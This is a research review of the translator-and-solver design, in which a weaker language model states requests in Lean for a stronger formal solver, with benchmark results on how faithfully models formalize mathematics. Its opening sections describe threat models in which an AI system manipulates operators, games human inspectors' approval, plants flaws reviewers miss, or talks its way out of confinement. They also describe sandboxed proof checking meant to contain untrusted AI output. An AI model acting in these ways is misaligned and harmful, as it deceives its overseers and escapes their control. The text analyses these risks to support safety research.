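# How capable a translator model must be to serve a superhuman formal solver

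## What is the translator-and-solver design, and what does it ask of the translator?

A translator-and-solver design is a proposed way of building a very capable AI system from two parts. The solver, by far the stronger, works only in a formal language, which has rules so exact that a program can check an answer. Its developers train it only on formal problems. The translator is a language model that turns a person's request into a formal statement, passes that statement to the solver, and puts the solver's answer back into plain language.

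The design is meant to improve safety. Many of the ways a highly capable system could do harm involve influencing or deceiving people, such as by talking an operator into something or placing a flaw where a reviewer is unlikely to look. To do this well, a system needs some working model of human beings. The hope is that a solver trained only on formal problems will lack one. The translator has such a model, but it is supposed to be too weak to do much with it and simple enough for its developers to understand well, though "understand well" needs its own definition.

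The design therefore depends on the translator staying weak. If putting frontier requests into formal terms takes a model nearly as knowledgeable as the solver, the developers must use as their translator a strong general model trained on vast amounts of human text, the kind of model they meant to avoid using there.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the design is the Oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) argues that this restriction is not enough, because even a perfectly confined Oracle affects the world through its answers, and a skilled one might persuade its controllers to let it out. One remedy the paper proposes is to allow only answers from a fixed list that people believe to be safe.

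Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, proposed working on "domain-specific oracles", components that answer questions in a single field. Their primitive examples for mathematics were computer algebra systems, which solve equations and integrals symbolically. These systems make mistakes. One that they tested gave 1 as the solution of an equation whose left side is undefined at 1, because the software had simplified a fraction before solving. Sarma and Hay therefore wanted to combine computer algebra with theorem provers, which require every step to follow from axioms. Checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding it. They also thought the ordinary-language question-answering systems of the day were built in too many different ways to analyze rigorously. A translator is a system of that general kind, although language models have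 since become much more uniform. Finally, they warned that a flaw that is harmless when people use a narrow oracle alone could become dangerous once a larger, more general system can exploit it to manipulate a user. This is one reason the translator's strength matters even if the solver is safe.

The argument for keeping information about people out of the solver's training comes mostly from Kumar and Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models* (early 2019). They imagine an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city, with human inspectors who test its designs on invented data. If the system has no model of the inspectors, a design that looks good to them is fair evidence that the design is good. If it does model them, it may have designed for their approval, which makes passing the inspection weaker evidence. They also think a small bug could turn a system that models people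 accurately into one that uses that model to manipulate them.

The same essay states the problem the translator is there to solve, which is that someone has to convert useful but vague tasks into exact ones that make no reference to people. On a strict reading of the proposal, this must be done by either a human or a system that does not itself model humans. A language model is neither, so the translator-and-solver design compromises on the original idea by allowing human modelling, but only in the weaker component, the translator. Kumar and Garrabrant add that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it, so a solver's ignorance of people is a matter of degree.

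*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a solver without a translator, which it calls "STEM AI". Developers train the model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it considers nothing else. Hubinger expected the very best systems of this type to develop goals at odds with people's, and hoped that this would be easier to prevent if the systems had no models of humans. He also noted that a model that thinks only about its permitted subjects could still create other models that think about more. Such a system might bring enormous benefits through work on protein folding or nanotechnology, but it could not help align other AI systems to human purposes, because its safety depends on never thinking about humans.

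A forum post, *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, describes something closer to a solver in the strict sense. Its model trains by trying to prove or disprove random well-formed strings, and guessing who is asking or why would barely improve its results. A mathematician acts as the translator by typing in the definitions by hand, which is laborious even though they don't have to write any proofs. To ask about a gradient, they must define gradients through limits, limits through the usual inequalities, and real numbers through sets, down to the axioms.

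AlphaProof is a working system with a similar design. Google DeepMind (2024) described how its "formalizer network" translated about a million mathematical problems into a formal language, and its "solver network" learned by searching for proofs or disproofs of them. AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry together solved four of the six problems of an International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver medallist's score, as Nature Asia (2025) reported. The million translations were used only for training, where a faulty translation does little harm because it is still a problem that the solver can try to settle. A translator that serves people does not have this margin for error. AlphaProof's solver also learned from human writing. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it began as a pre-trained language model, which its developers then tuned on mathematics and code. AlphaProof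 therefore shows that two networks can divide the work, but not how strong a solver would become without the human text.

### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

AlphaProof works in the formal language Lean, which is also used in most of the evidence on machine translation into formal terms. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Its shared library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, has passed 1.6 million lines, according to *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026). The kernel is the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects a finished proof. According to Lean's manual, the kernel does nothing else, and its underlying theory is simple enough for other people to write independent versions. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original.

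Take the ancient theorem that the prime numbers never run out. In Lean, with Mathlib's definition of a prime, one can state it like this:

```
theorem more_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

In words, for every natural number n there is a natural number p such that p is larger than n *and* p is prime. A proof would follow on the next lines, and the kernel would check it. The result of the check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or why. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, base a safety programme on the fact that a reliable check that takes little compute works even on proofs from a system that nobody trusts.

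Now change one symbol:

```
theorem more_primes' : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p
```

The arrow means "if … then", so the line now claims that for every n there is some p such that, *if* p is larger than n, then p is prime. Taking p = 2 proves this in one line, because 2 is prime and the "if … then" therefore holds for every n. The proof is unrelated to whether there are infinitely many primes. Lean still accepts the second statement just as it does the first, and its kernel accepts a valid proof of either.

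Both statements *compile*, meaning they obey the rules of the language. Only the first is *faithful*, meaning it says what the person meant. The second is a *misformalization*, a statement that compiles but is not faithful. *Autoformalization*, machine translation from ordinary language into a formal one, can produce text that does not compile or text that is misformalized. The compiler catches only the first kind of failure. Misformalizations are common because the symbols in ordinary mathematical writing, as *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) points out, depend on the surrounding prose for much of their meaning. A translator has to supply in the formal text whatever the prose left to the reader.

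The Lean manual's advice on checking proofs makes the same distinction between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk situations, including "unaligned AI", it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the theorem into a "challenge" file in a trusted environment. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which keeps harmful code from reaching the rest of the machine. According to Lean's page for the tool, it confirms that the proof establishes the same statement as the challenge, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

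That is strong protection against a dishonest solver, but the manual also lists what a user must still take on trust. Most of these assumptions are technical: the logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, and no single bug affects all the checkers at once. The remaining assumption is that the challenge file, which the translator writes in a translator-and-solver system, contains no human error or misleading wording.

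Kernel checking does not verify that a Lean statement matches the English sentence it was translated from, and enthusiasts for formal proof sometimes overlook this. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits AlphaProof's kernel-checked outputs with "completely eliminating 'hallucinations'". That claim is fair only for the proofs, and it depends on the technical assumptions just listed.

### Three jobs and four abilities

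The translator must state the problem formally, check that the statement is faithful, and explain the solver's answer. Suppose, for example, that a railway engineer asks for a signalling program that never lets two trains onto the same section of track, and the solver returns a program with a proof that it meets the formal statement.

To state the problem, the translator must decide what a section is, when a train counts as being on it (a long train can straddle two), and what "never" covers, such as whether it includes during a power failure.

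Checking the finished statement is a different task from writing it, because the checker must look for unintended programs that the statement would permit. A program that holds every signal at red would satisfy the request as worded, and so would almost any program if the formal definitions happened to allow only one train on the line. The checker can be the same model, a second model or a person.

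The translator's last task is to tell the engineer what the program does and which assumptions the proof rests on, such as that the brakes always work. A good explanation can expose a bad formal statement, for example by revealing that the program is safe only because no train ever moves. But the translator, unlike the solver, models people, so by Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about inspectors, a convincing explanation from it is weaker evidence than the kernel's check of the proof.

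These jobs may call on four abilities:

- command of ordinary language, to follow the request and write a readable reply;
- command of formal syntax, including which definitions Mathlib already offers and what they are called;
- knowledge of the subject, here railways;
- judgement of intent, which is what tells the translator that the engineer wants the trains to run.

A compiler gives immediate and reliable feedback on formal syntax, so a modest model can keep trying until its text compiles. No comparable program exists for the other abilities. Judging intent poses a safety problem because it requires modelling humans, but a translator that can't do it at all will hand over the all-red railway without comment.

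### The two opposed answers

Miranda makes a clear case for a weak translator. Most people could not audit a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is long, but the theorem itself is short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The kernel checks the proof, so a person only has to verify that a brief Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly. Miranda warns that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all", but he holds that checking a translation takes dramatically less work than checking a proof. If that is right, the difficulty of a problem falls almost entirely on the solver, and the translator can be a modest model whose short outputs people read for themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro would likewise rely on people, who would write the specifications with AI assistance. They think some valuable specifications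 are easy to write, such as one requiring that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

The opposite view is that Fermat's theorem makes the translator's job look too easy. The theorem needs only whole numbers, powers and an equals sign, which Lean has had for years. A request at the frontier of a field may use notions that no library defines, and someone must then build those definitions before anyone can write the short statement. Building them correctly takes expert understanding, including tacit knowledge that experts rely on but do not write down. A weak model lacks this understanding and cannot tell that it does. Kumar and Garrabrant add a problem beyond expertise, which is that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. They found it hard to see how a machine could turn vague tasks into correct specifications without modelling humans.

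Supporters of the second view can point to how long human experts have taken to formalize entire proofs. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* lists five years for the Four Colour Theorem and eleven for the Kepler Conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In this design, however, the solver handles the proof, and these figures are weak evidence of how long the statements alone took to formalize.

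The two sides disagree about whether the length of a statement indicates how much knowledge it takes to write it. Most of the measurements that could settle this come from mathematics, where definitions are unusually sharp and Mathlib already contains a great many of them, so applying the results to engineering or biology requires further argument. Miranda's own account leaves the question open. He writes that to check a formal result, he needs to keep in mind the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. The definitions for Fermat's theorem are school arithmetic, while those for the signalling program include what counts as a train.

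## How accurately do language models state mathematics formally, and what does size add?

The earliest evidence about size comes from *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wu, Jiang and colleagues had four general language models translate school and olympiad problems for Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. The models had not been trained to formalize mathematics. Each prompt gave a few worked examples, followed by a new problem to translate.

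Three of the models were versions of Google's PaLM with 8, 64 and 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The fourth was OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on a lot of program code. Wu and colleagues compared them using BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short runs of words in a translation also occur in a human's version. PaLM's score rose with size from 31 to 43 to 50 on algebra problems, and from 22 to 31 to 36 on number theory. Codex scored higher than the largest PaLM on both (57 and 43), perhaps because its training data included more formal text. One word problem asks how many girls at a school would be left over if they lined up in rows of four, given that rows of eight leave seven over. Only the largest of the three PaLMs could formalize it.

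BLEU measures how closely a statement's text matches a reference, which is a poor measure of whether the two mean the same thing. In the prime-number example, replacing "and" with "if … then" changes one symbol, so the score would stay high even though the statement has lost its content. A faithful statement that lists its assumptions in a different order would score lower. BLEU also doesn't check whether the text compiles.

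Wu and colleagues read 150 of Codex's translations by hand and found 38 (25%) entirely correct. The most common error, in 46 of the 150, was failing to match an ordinary concept to its formal definition. Asked about a linear function, Codex wrote `linear f`, as though Isabelle already had a definition by that name. When the prompt included a loosely related example that explained what a line is, Codex got the translation right. So even in 2022, adding knowledge to the prompt could fix an error that one might have blamed on the model being too small.

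### University textbooks

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used a harder test of 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. A translation passed if it compiled and both OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro graded its faithfulness at 9 or more out of 10. They did not compare translations with a reference text, because a statement at this level can have several faithful Lean versions. The pass rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by a separate system.

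| System | Compiles | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover (trained to write proofs) | 11% | 5% |
| Goedel-Prover (trained to write proofs) | 21% | 6% |
| Herald (trained to formalize) | 22% | 10% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer (trained to formalize) | 34% | 12% |
| StepFun-Formalizer (trained to formalize) | 20% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one attempt | 29% | 27% |
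| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt (GPT-5.2 the only judge) | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt (GPT-5.2 the only judge) | 96% | 83% |

Models trained to write proofs did worst, so being good at Lean proofs evidently doesn't make a model a good translator. These models often began proving the theorem when the prompt asked only for its statement, or produced no usable statement.

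GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro fail differently, mostly on Lean's syntax and Mathlib's names. Few of their single attempts compiled, but the rule accepted 45 of GPT-5.2's 54 compiling translations and 62 of Gemini's 65. These acceptance rates may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, since the statements that compile at the first attempt are probably the easy ones.

The two later models, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, write Lean that nearly always compiles, without using tools, and GPT-5.2 accepts 83% of the statements from each. Judged the same way, GPT-5.2's own one-attempt score is 21%. The gain is very large, but the 83% figure is uncertain. Gemini was not available as a second judge for these runs, although leaving it out changes the results for the eight earlier systems by at most three statements each. GPT-5.2 is also older than the models it graded, and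 a separate review attributed only 4 of its 54 rejections to translation errors, so 83% may be too low. But nobody reviewed the translations it accepted. Both models may also have been trained on the four textbooks, which are public. The books contain no Lean answers, but familiarity with the surrounding chapters might still help a model interpret an isolated exercise.

The comparison is also between model generations, not sizes. A newer model may have more parameters, but it may also have trained on more Lean code or for longer on mathematical reasoning, and the 62-point difference does not show which of these mattered.

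### What the tools add

The agent in the table is GPT-5.2 with three tools. It can compile its draft and read the error messages, look up names and definitions in Mathlib or on the web, and get a first draft from Herald. Zhang and colleagues ran the agent on all 227 statements with each of the eight combinations of these tools, which shows what each tool contributes.

Compiler feedback helps most. Alone, it raises the number of compiling translations from 54 to 203 and the number of accepted ones from 45 to 127. Search alone raises the accepted number to 80, and Herald's drafts alone raise it to 56. All three together give 131, only four more than feedback alone. Once the agent has feedback, adding search increases accepted statements by too little to distinguish from chance, but it reduces the number that compile but are wrong by the rule from 76 to 57.

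Those 76 are a side effect of feedback. Averaged over the combinations, feedback lets another 49% of the statements compile, but the rule rejects nearly half of the translations gained. Human reviewers read all 67 compiling translations from the full agent that the rule had rejected and judged 54 of them unfaithful.

One of these came from an exercise in complex analysis. A function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and it sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition requires only that, at each point, *some* loop can shrink to a point, which is always true because a path that never moves counts as a loop. In another exercise, a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The agent's Lean statement is false, though it looks like a word-for-word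 rendering, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse to be zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every assumption but lacks the identity. To avoid this error, a translator has to know a Mathlib convention that no textbook mentions.

The agent's design probably encourages such errors. The agent is instructed to check faithfulness, but a run stops as soon as the text compiles, even if the agent hasn't checked. With feedback available, the rule accepted 83% of the results that took one or two steps and under 12% of those that took nineteen or more. This drop is consistent with repeated repair damaging the meaning, but doesn't prove it, because difficult statements also take more steps.

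The tools close about three fifths of the gap between GPT-5.2's unaided score and that of the newer models. They also narrow the differences between models of similar age. Without tools, GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 score between 20% and 33%, and with all three tools they score between 58% and 65%. This is encouraging for someone who wants a weak translator, because a compiler and a library search are ordinary programs, and nobody has to trust them to understand people.

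However, part of this gain may come from having more attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the agent with a model that tries several times without reading the error messages. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on FATE, a set of algebra problems at three levels of difficulty. With gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, a single attempt passed the paper's check 26% of the time. Three independent attempts raised this to 41%, and up to three rounds of feedback also gave 41%. Feedback did help beyond the extra attempts with Qwen3-235B, which passed 7% of the time with one attempt, 19% with three attempts and 29% with feedback. Looking up Mathlib definitions added at most 3 points on its own, but combining it with feedback raised the pass rates to 48% for gpt-oss-120b and 36% for Qwen3-235B.

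### Smaller models with better training

If the model that writes the statement has to be weak, the obvious remedy is to train it for that one job. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, tried this on Lean projects that formalize research-level mathematics. These projects can run to tens of thousands of lines and build up their own definitions. In the test, a model reads a project file up to some point, along with the next passage of the paper being formalized, and writes the next definition or statement. A judge model then assesses separately whether the result means the same as the passage and whether it is the same statement as the one in the project.

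Researchers spent a few hours training a small add-on for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The add-on had 0.4% as many parameters as the model, and its training data was 3,256 examples from other projects. Agreement with the test projects' own statements rose from 30% to 39%. This was a larger gain than size gave, since gpt-oss-120b, which is about four times as large, reached only 33%. An untuned model with 32 billion parameters reached 22%.

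Training did not improve the model's agreement with the *paper's* text, which stayed at 36%. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to make the same choices as the projects. Some of those choices are necessary, such as adding an assumption that the paper leaves to the reader. Others are closer to convention. For example, one project stated a bound on factorials for even numbers only. The untuned model wrote a stronger and equally correct version for all natural numbers, which counted as a mismatch. If a statement counts as good when it matches either the paper or the project, the score rises from 43% before training to 46% after, a far smaller gain.

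The training worked only when it consisted of actual Lean. A second add-on learned to name the kind of change a project would make, such as an altered assumption or a different representation, but it had no effect on agreement. Giving the models the correct names in the prompt also changed little. With 920 examples instead of 3,256, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. All the examples came from places where a project departs from its paper, and Khaitan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ordinary passages from the same projects, so any Lean from such projects might have worked as well.

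The study gave seven open models one attempt each, without a compiler, and tested no closed frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra, so its results don't show that small models beat the best ones. Absolute scores were low for all seven models. They were lowest on the new definitions that a frontier request may need, where the tuned model and gpt-oss-120b each matched the project about one time in six.

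Pu and colleagues' MathForm-8B is stronger evidence for specialized training. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 367,000 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, then on 3,000 harder problems, rewarding each translation that compiled and satisfied a judge. It scored 72% over six benchmarks, compared with 68% for the best specialized model with 32 billion parameters and 17% for the 8-billion-parameter model it started from.

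Two large general models still did better, Qwen3.7-Plus with 83% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 77%. Much of the difference comes from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, where MathForm-8B's output compiled for 93% of the problems but was faithful for only 47%. The two general models were faithful on 87% and 81%. On the other five benchmarks, MathForm-8B averaged slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Combinatorics problems often describe an arrangement or a procedure in words, and turning that into mathematics may require general understanding that training on Lean does not supply, though Pu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

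### Scores that a model awarded

In MathForm's figures, a problem counts as solved if the judge accepts any of eight attempts. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) showed in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that such a score can overstate accuracy. They rechecked results on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems from which Wu and colleagues had also drawn. Given 128 attempts per problem, Herald faithfully translated 97.5% of the test problems according to an automatic judge, but only 62.7% according to human reviewers. For Kimina-Autoformalizer, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

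When each translator had a single attempt, model grading gave lower scores than human grading: 50% against 55% for Herald, and 59% against 88% for Kimina. The judge was therefore not simply too lenient. But a judge that makes mistakes in both directions becomes too lenient over enough attempts, because a single wrong acceptance counts as a success. Suppose a translator always fails on some problem, and the judge wrongly accepts each failure with an independent probability of 3%. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance in n attempts is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or about 22% for eight attempts and 98% for 128.

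The inflated scores hid how badly translators and provers worked together. When Ospanov and colleagues connected such systems and compared the final theorems with the original problems, they found that the combination had solved 35% of them. Published figures of about 97% for the best translator and 71% for a prover suggest it would solve roughly 69%. Mistranslation caused part of the shortfall, and the benchmark caused the rest, because the formal and informal versions of more than half its problems did not match. The formal statements were often easier than the originals, so a prover that did well on them struggled with faithful translations. Sixteen of the formal statements could not be proved at all. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the statements, and on the corrected benchmark the best combination of translator and prover solved about 70% of the problems.

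Pu and colleagues also had two human experts judge one randomly chosen attempt per problem. In this check, MathForm-8B's score falls from 97% to 77% on the easiest level of FATE and from 63% to 42% on the middle level. The judge changed and only one attempt counts instead of eight, and the effects of these two changes can't be separated here. MathForm-8B's lead over the best 32-billion-parameter specialist also shrinks, to 3 points on one level and 1 on the other. Even so, a well-trained small model can match a specialist four times its size, which is useful for the translator-and-solver design. A person making a request needs one correct statement, so eight candidates help only if something can reliably pick out the faithful one.

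### Size, training data and tools

Pu and colleagues tested a small and a large version of several model families under the same conditions, so their results allow a fairly direct estimate of what size adds. All scores are averages over their six benchmarks, using the best of eight attempts.

| Family | 7–8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (general, no special training) | 17.1% | 36.6% | 19.5 |
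| StepFun-Formalizer | 39.6% | 44.5% | 4.9 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | 60.1% | 63.7% | 3.7 |
| ReForm | 66.2% | 68.4% | 2.2 |

Roughly quadrupling a general model's parameters doubles its score, while the same increase adds 2 to 5 points for models trained to formalize. A ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain the specialists' smaller gains, since Qwen3.7-Plus scores 83% on the same problems. Specialized training seems to supply much of what a general model would gain from being larger, mainly knowledge of Lean and Mathlib. CombiBench is a partial exception, where the larger version gains 7 or 8 points in two of the three specialist families. Untuned Qwen3 rises from 7% to 27% to 50% on CombiBench as it grows from 8 to 32 to 235 billion parameters (the largest uses only 22 billion at a time).

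Training data has the largest effect measured at a fixed model size. It accounts for most of the 55-point gap between MathForm-8B and its starting model, and its quality matters as well as its quantity. Pu and colleagues trained that same starting model on 100,000 examples from each of three collections, using the same procedure each time. The resulting models translated 41%, 47% and 60% of statements faithfully. The two better collections produced almost identical compile rates, so the advantage of the best one was in preserving the statements' meaning.

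To make those examples for MathForm-8B's training, gpt-oss-120b drafted each formal statement with the help of Mathlib search and compiler errors, and another model with 32 billion parameters judged the results. Training on them gave the small model much of the larger model's tool-assisted ability. On the middle level of FATE, about 40% of MathForm-8B's single attempts passed the check, compared with 19% for gpt-oss-120b unaided and 44% with all its tools. The translator-and-solver design might therefore need a strong general model to prepare the translator's training data, even if that model plays no part in answering requests. The developers could at least inspect the data before using it.

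Training also helps a small model only on the kinds of problems its examples cover. Kimina-Autoformalizer has 7 billion parameters, and human reviewers judged 88% of its single attempts faithful on the miniF2F test problems. In 2022, formalizing one word problem from that benchmark required PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. On the university textbooks, Kimina-Autoformalizer scores only 12%. Different judges produced the two figures, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap. The more likely reason is that existing training sets concentrate on competition-style algebra and number theory, as Pu and colleagues note.

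Tools help most where a model's knowledge of Lean is weakest. Feedback more than doubled GPT-5.2's score because three quarters of its unaided translations did not compile. GPT-6 Astra compiles 94% at the first attempt, which leaves few compile errors to fix. Nobody has yet reported how it performs on these statements with tools.

The jump from GPT-5.2 to the newest models is the hardest result to interpret, because size, training data, training methods and possible familiarity with the textbooks all changed at once. Most of the gain may be knowledge of Lean, which a small model could also learn, or it may equally be a better grasp of mathematics, which is harder to fit into a small model. Testing a tuned small model against a frontier model within the same research projects would help decide between these explanations, but Khaitan and colleagues tested no frontier model, and the statements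 Zhang and colleagues used stop at textbook level.

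## Is stating a problem formally easier than solving it?

The measurements so far compare translators with one another, but a weak translator makes sense only if stating a problem formally takes much less ability than solving it.

Miranda argues that stating a problem formally is easier than solving it because the statement can be much shorter than the proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. AI-generated proofs show the same imbalance. In August 2026, OpenAI published AI solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean files attached. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* says that checking the translation means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

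But a count of statements leaves out the definitions. Every name in a formal statement refers to a definition, which usually depends on further definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes what the statement means.

### A statement of one line

The Erdős–Straus conjecture is that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is a sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture was still open in August 2026. One can state it in Lean like this:

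```
theorem erdos_straus : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧ (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

The one trap is forgetting the `ℚ` that makes Lean treat 4/n as a fraction. Without it, Lean divides whole numbers and drops the remainder, so 4/n is 0 for every n above 4. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is also 0, which proves the statement for all those n. (For n = 3 and n = 4, x, y and z can be 1, 2 and 3.) A translator has to know this convention and understand fractions, but it doesn't need to know how to attack the conjecture.

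The line is short because Lean and Mathlib already define everything in it, including the fractions.

### A definition on top of many others

Perfectoid spaces are at the opposite extreme. Peter Scholze introduced them in 2012 in arithmetic geometry, which applies geometric methods to questions about numbers. Buzzard, Commelin and Massot (2019), in *Formalising perfectoid spaces*, defined them in Lean. Their last line is shorter than the Erdős–Straus conjecture:

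```
def PerfectoidSpace := {X : CLVRS // is_perfectoid X}
```

A perfectoid space is a kind of CLVRS ("complete locally valued ringed space"), which is a space with a ring of functions attached to each open region and a way of measuring the size of those functions at each point. In a perfectoid space, every point also lies in a region that matches a certain model space, built from a ring with four further properties.

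Most of the work went into constructing the model spaces, which required proofs as well as definitions. The construction completes a ring, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between the fractions, and Lean does not accept the result as a ring without a proof that addition and multiplication carry over. The team also had to get a change into Mathlib, which held up part of the project for a week.

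Even then it was hard to test whether the definition was right. It differs from the published one in two places, and the team had not formalized the theorems in the literature that show the versions agree. The only example they had built was the empty space, and that took some work. A faulty definition that only the empty space satisfied would have passed this test. At that point, the assurance that the Lean text meant what Scholze meant came from three mathematicians who understood the subject.

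Buzzard and colleagues thought that even stating Scholze's theorems in Lean "would be an achievement", and that formalizing his results would take many person-decades. The length argument is therefore right that the proofs are far longer than the statements, but wrong that this makes the theorems easy to state.

A translator has to write the statement itself plus every definition that the library lacks. Mathlib already supplies a great many definitions. In July 2026 it contained 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026).

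### Theorems from recent papers

Most research theorems fall between these two examples. In *FORMALTCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 143 papers accepted in 2025 and 2026 by four leading conferences in theoretical computer science, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can do and how fast. For each paper, experts chose a central theorem, wrote it out in self-contained English, and produced a Lean statement with a complete Lean proof. The proofs average 1,888 lines. The theorems are so recent that the models are unlikely to have memorized them. When Wang and colleagues gave two of the strongest models fragments of the papers, the models' continuations shared little wording with the originals.

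In the stating task, a model receives the English theorem and must write a Lean statement, including every definition that Mathlib doesn't supply. In the proving task, it receives the experts' Lean statement with all its definitions and must write a proof. The models had eight attempts at each task and could compile their drafts. The table gives the number of theorems, out of 143, in brackets.

| Model | Stating | Proving |
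|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 2.8% (4) | 14.0% (20) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.6% (8) | 18.2% (26) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 10.5% (15) | 26.6% (38) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | 2.1% (3) | 7.7% (11) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.1% (13) | 23.8% (34) |
| Claude Opus 5 (largest) | 11.2% (16) | 28.7% (41) |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (smaller) | 7.0% (10) | 17.5% (25) |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro (larger) | 8.4% (12) | 21.0% (30) |

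Every model proved at least twice as many theorems as it stated formally. Wang and colleagues conclude that formalizing statements is the main bottleneck for AI research in the field.

Model size mattered at least as much for stating problems as for proving them, which is another reason to doubt that a small translator could serve a large solver well. From GPT-5.6 Sol down to Luna, the number of proofs falls by about half and the number of accepted statements by almost three quarters. In the Claude family, statements fall by 81% and proofs by 73%, although Haiku 4.5 is also from an earlier generation than the other two. The two DeepSeek models differ by a sixth on both tasks. These percentages are rough because the smallest models had only three or four accepted statements.

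The small models do much better in English. In another task, a model expands a summary of fewer than 36 words into a precise English theorem, and a grading model awards up to 100 points. Sol scores 67 and Luna 56. These scores are not comparable with pass rates, but they suggest that Luna can often work out roughly what the theorem should claim and fails when it has to build the objects in Lean.

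### What the equivalence check misses

The stating scores are probably too low, perhaps by a lot, because a statement counts as correct only if an automatic search can prove it equivalent to the experts' statement.

One theorem in the test is about a data structure that stores n lists of zeros and ones and answers a certain kind of query about them within a given time. To state this in Lean, a translator has to decide what counts as a data structure and as one step of computation. One translator might describe a machine with memory cells, and another might count operations on the lists directly. Both versions could be faithful, but proving them equivalent requires a separate theorem showing that each kind of machine can imitate the other fast enough. If the search doesn't find that proof, the statement scores zero.

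A more powerful search would not fix this, because any two true statements imply each other. A search that could prove the conference theorems outright would accept every true statement, however irrelevant. The check is informative only if its search is too weak to prove the theorems outright, but a weak search misses faithful statements whose definitions differ from the reference's.

The reference statements make a match even less likely. Experts extracted each one from a finished Lean proof, which GPT-5.6 Sol had drafted piece by piece under their supervision. Each statement's definitions suit that proof, and the model being tested cannot see them.

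Claude Opus 5 proved 25 more theorems than it stated, and the check rejected its statements for 127 theorems. If an expert would have accepted a statement for one in five of those 127, Opus 5 would have stated as many theorems as it proved, and the headline result would disappear. For Sol, the fraction needed is slightly lower.

How the benchmark was made gives some idea of whether one in five is plausible. Experts made substantive corrections to 31% of the formal theorems that Sol drafted for it and left the other 69% more or less as drafted, yet Sol scores 10.5% in the test. Some of that gap is real, because Sol had the whole paper and an expert-checked proof plan when drafting, and reviewers who start from a draft may accept choices they would not have made themselves. Still, stating would no longer rank as harder than proving even if the check's misses were much smaller than the gap.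 The claim that these models find stating harder than proving therefore does not hold up, and by the experts' standard stating may well be the easier task.

The test setup also favors the proving score. Every theorem already had a Lean proof, and the models were given finished formal statements, with definitions that had taken experts and a frontier model considerable work.

The comparison between model sizes is a little more reliable than the absolute scores, because the check may miss a similar share of faithful statements from every model. But weaker models might choose more unusual definitions, which could make the check miss more of their faithful statements.

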